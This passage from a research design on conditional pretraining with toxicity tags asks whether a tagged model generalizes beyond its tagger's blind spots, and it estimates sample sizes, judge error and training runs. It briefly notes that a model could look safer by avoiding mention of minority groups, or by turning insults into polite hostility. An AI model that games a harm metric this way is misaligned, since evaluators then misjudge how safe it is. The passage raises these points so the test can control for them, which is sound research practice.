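The most informative comparison is between the filtered model and the tagged model with the clean tag. Both expectations predict the tagged model will do better than the untagged one. Only the second predicts the tagged model will also do better than the filtered one, because the tagged model would have learned something from the flagged text that applies to stereotypes the tagger missed.

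Outputs written after the toxic tag provide evidence that is easier to collect. In the example, 400 of the 3,160 segments with that tag are implicitly toxic, which gives the 13%. If a model connected all harmful text with the toxic tag, about 40% of its outputs after that tag would be implicitly toxic. This evidence can't settle the question alone, since a model might write many stereotypes after the toxic tag and still write them after the clean one.

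The expectations also differ on which stereotypes disappear. If the tagger again catches 35% of stereotypes and 5% of coded remarks, a model that copied its blind spots would produce about 33% fewer stereotypes and about 2% fewer coded remarks. If coded remarks also fell by a third, the model would have generalized beyond its tags. To check this, the researchers would measure the tagger's recall on each kind of harm in a hand-labelled part of the training corpus, using the same threshold as for tagging, and compare it with the reduction in that kind of harm.

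A tagged model could also score well by avoiding mention of the group. The researchers should therefore count how many outputs mention the group and report what share of those are harmful. If the clean tag halves both the insults and the harmless statements about Muslims, the model mentions Muslims less often, but the same share of those mentions is harmful.

Under both expectations, insults should drop sharply on openly abusive prompts. These prompts are still worth including to check whether the clean tag works as intended before anyone interprets a small effect on stereotypes. They might also reveal that the tagged model replaces insults with polite hostility, which the tagger would count as a success.

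### How many outputs the test needs

Small differences between rare events take a lot of text to detect. For a comparison of two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of outputs per model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 1.65% takes about 23,000 outputs from each model. If the prompts led the untagged model to write a polite insult 20% of the time, the same proportional drop would be to 16.5%, and detecting it would take about 1,900 outputs from each model, roughly a twelfth as many.

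Larger effects need far fewer outputs:

| Question | Ordinary text | Prompts with ten times the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, or copied blind spots? (2% or 1.65%) | 23,000 | 1,900 |
| Copied blind spots, or half as much harm? (1.65% or 0.83%) | 2,800 | 250 |
| Copied blind spots, or almost no harm? (1.65% or 0.2%) | 700 | 60 |

So it would take little work to find out whether a tagged model has learned a much broader concept of toxicity than its tagger, but a lot of work to show that a tag with a small effect has any effect.

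These numbers are for a perfect scorer. With the recall and false positive rate of the judge in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the 1,900 outputs rise to about 5,000 and the 23,000 to about 360,000. The calculation also holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. If the tagged model mentions minorities less often, it will trigger fewer false alarms and look better than it is, and more outputs won't correct that. Having people check the flagged outputs removes most of this bias.

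The outputs must also be independent. Twenty-five continuations of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than single continuations of 25 prompts. If the correlation between continuations of the same prompt is 0.1, the required number of outputs rises by a factor of $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, from 1,900 to about 6,500. Writing more prompts is usually better.

The four models and their tags give eight settings. With one continuation per prompt, that makes about 15,000 outputs for each kind of high-risk prompt. Having three people rate each output would take about 46,000 ratings, compared with the 28,500 that Wang and colleagues collected. The same comparison on ordinary text would take about 550,000 ratings, which is hardly realistic unless a language model does most of the rating.

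The test needs several training runs of each model, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance and scoring more outputs can't correct for that. Three runs of each of the four models, at the size Korbak and colleagues used (124 million parameters), would take about 40 billion training tokens in total. Prabhumoye and colleagues used roughly 300 billion for just one of their larger runs, so a small version of the test is feasible. However, a model this small may be unable to learn a broader idea of toxicity, so a negative result would need repeating at a larger size.
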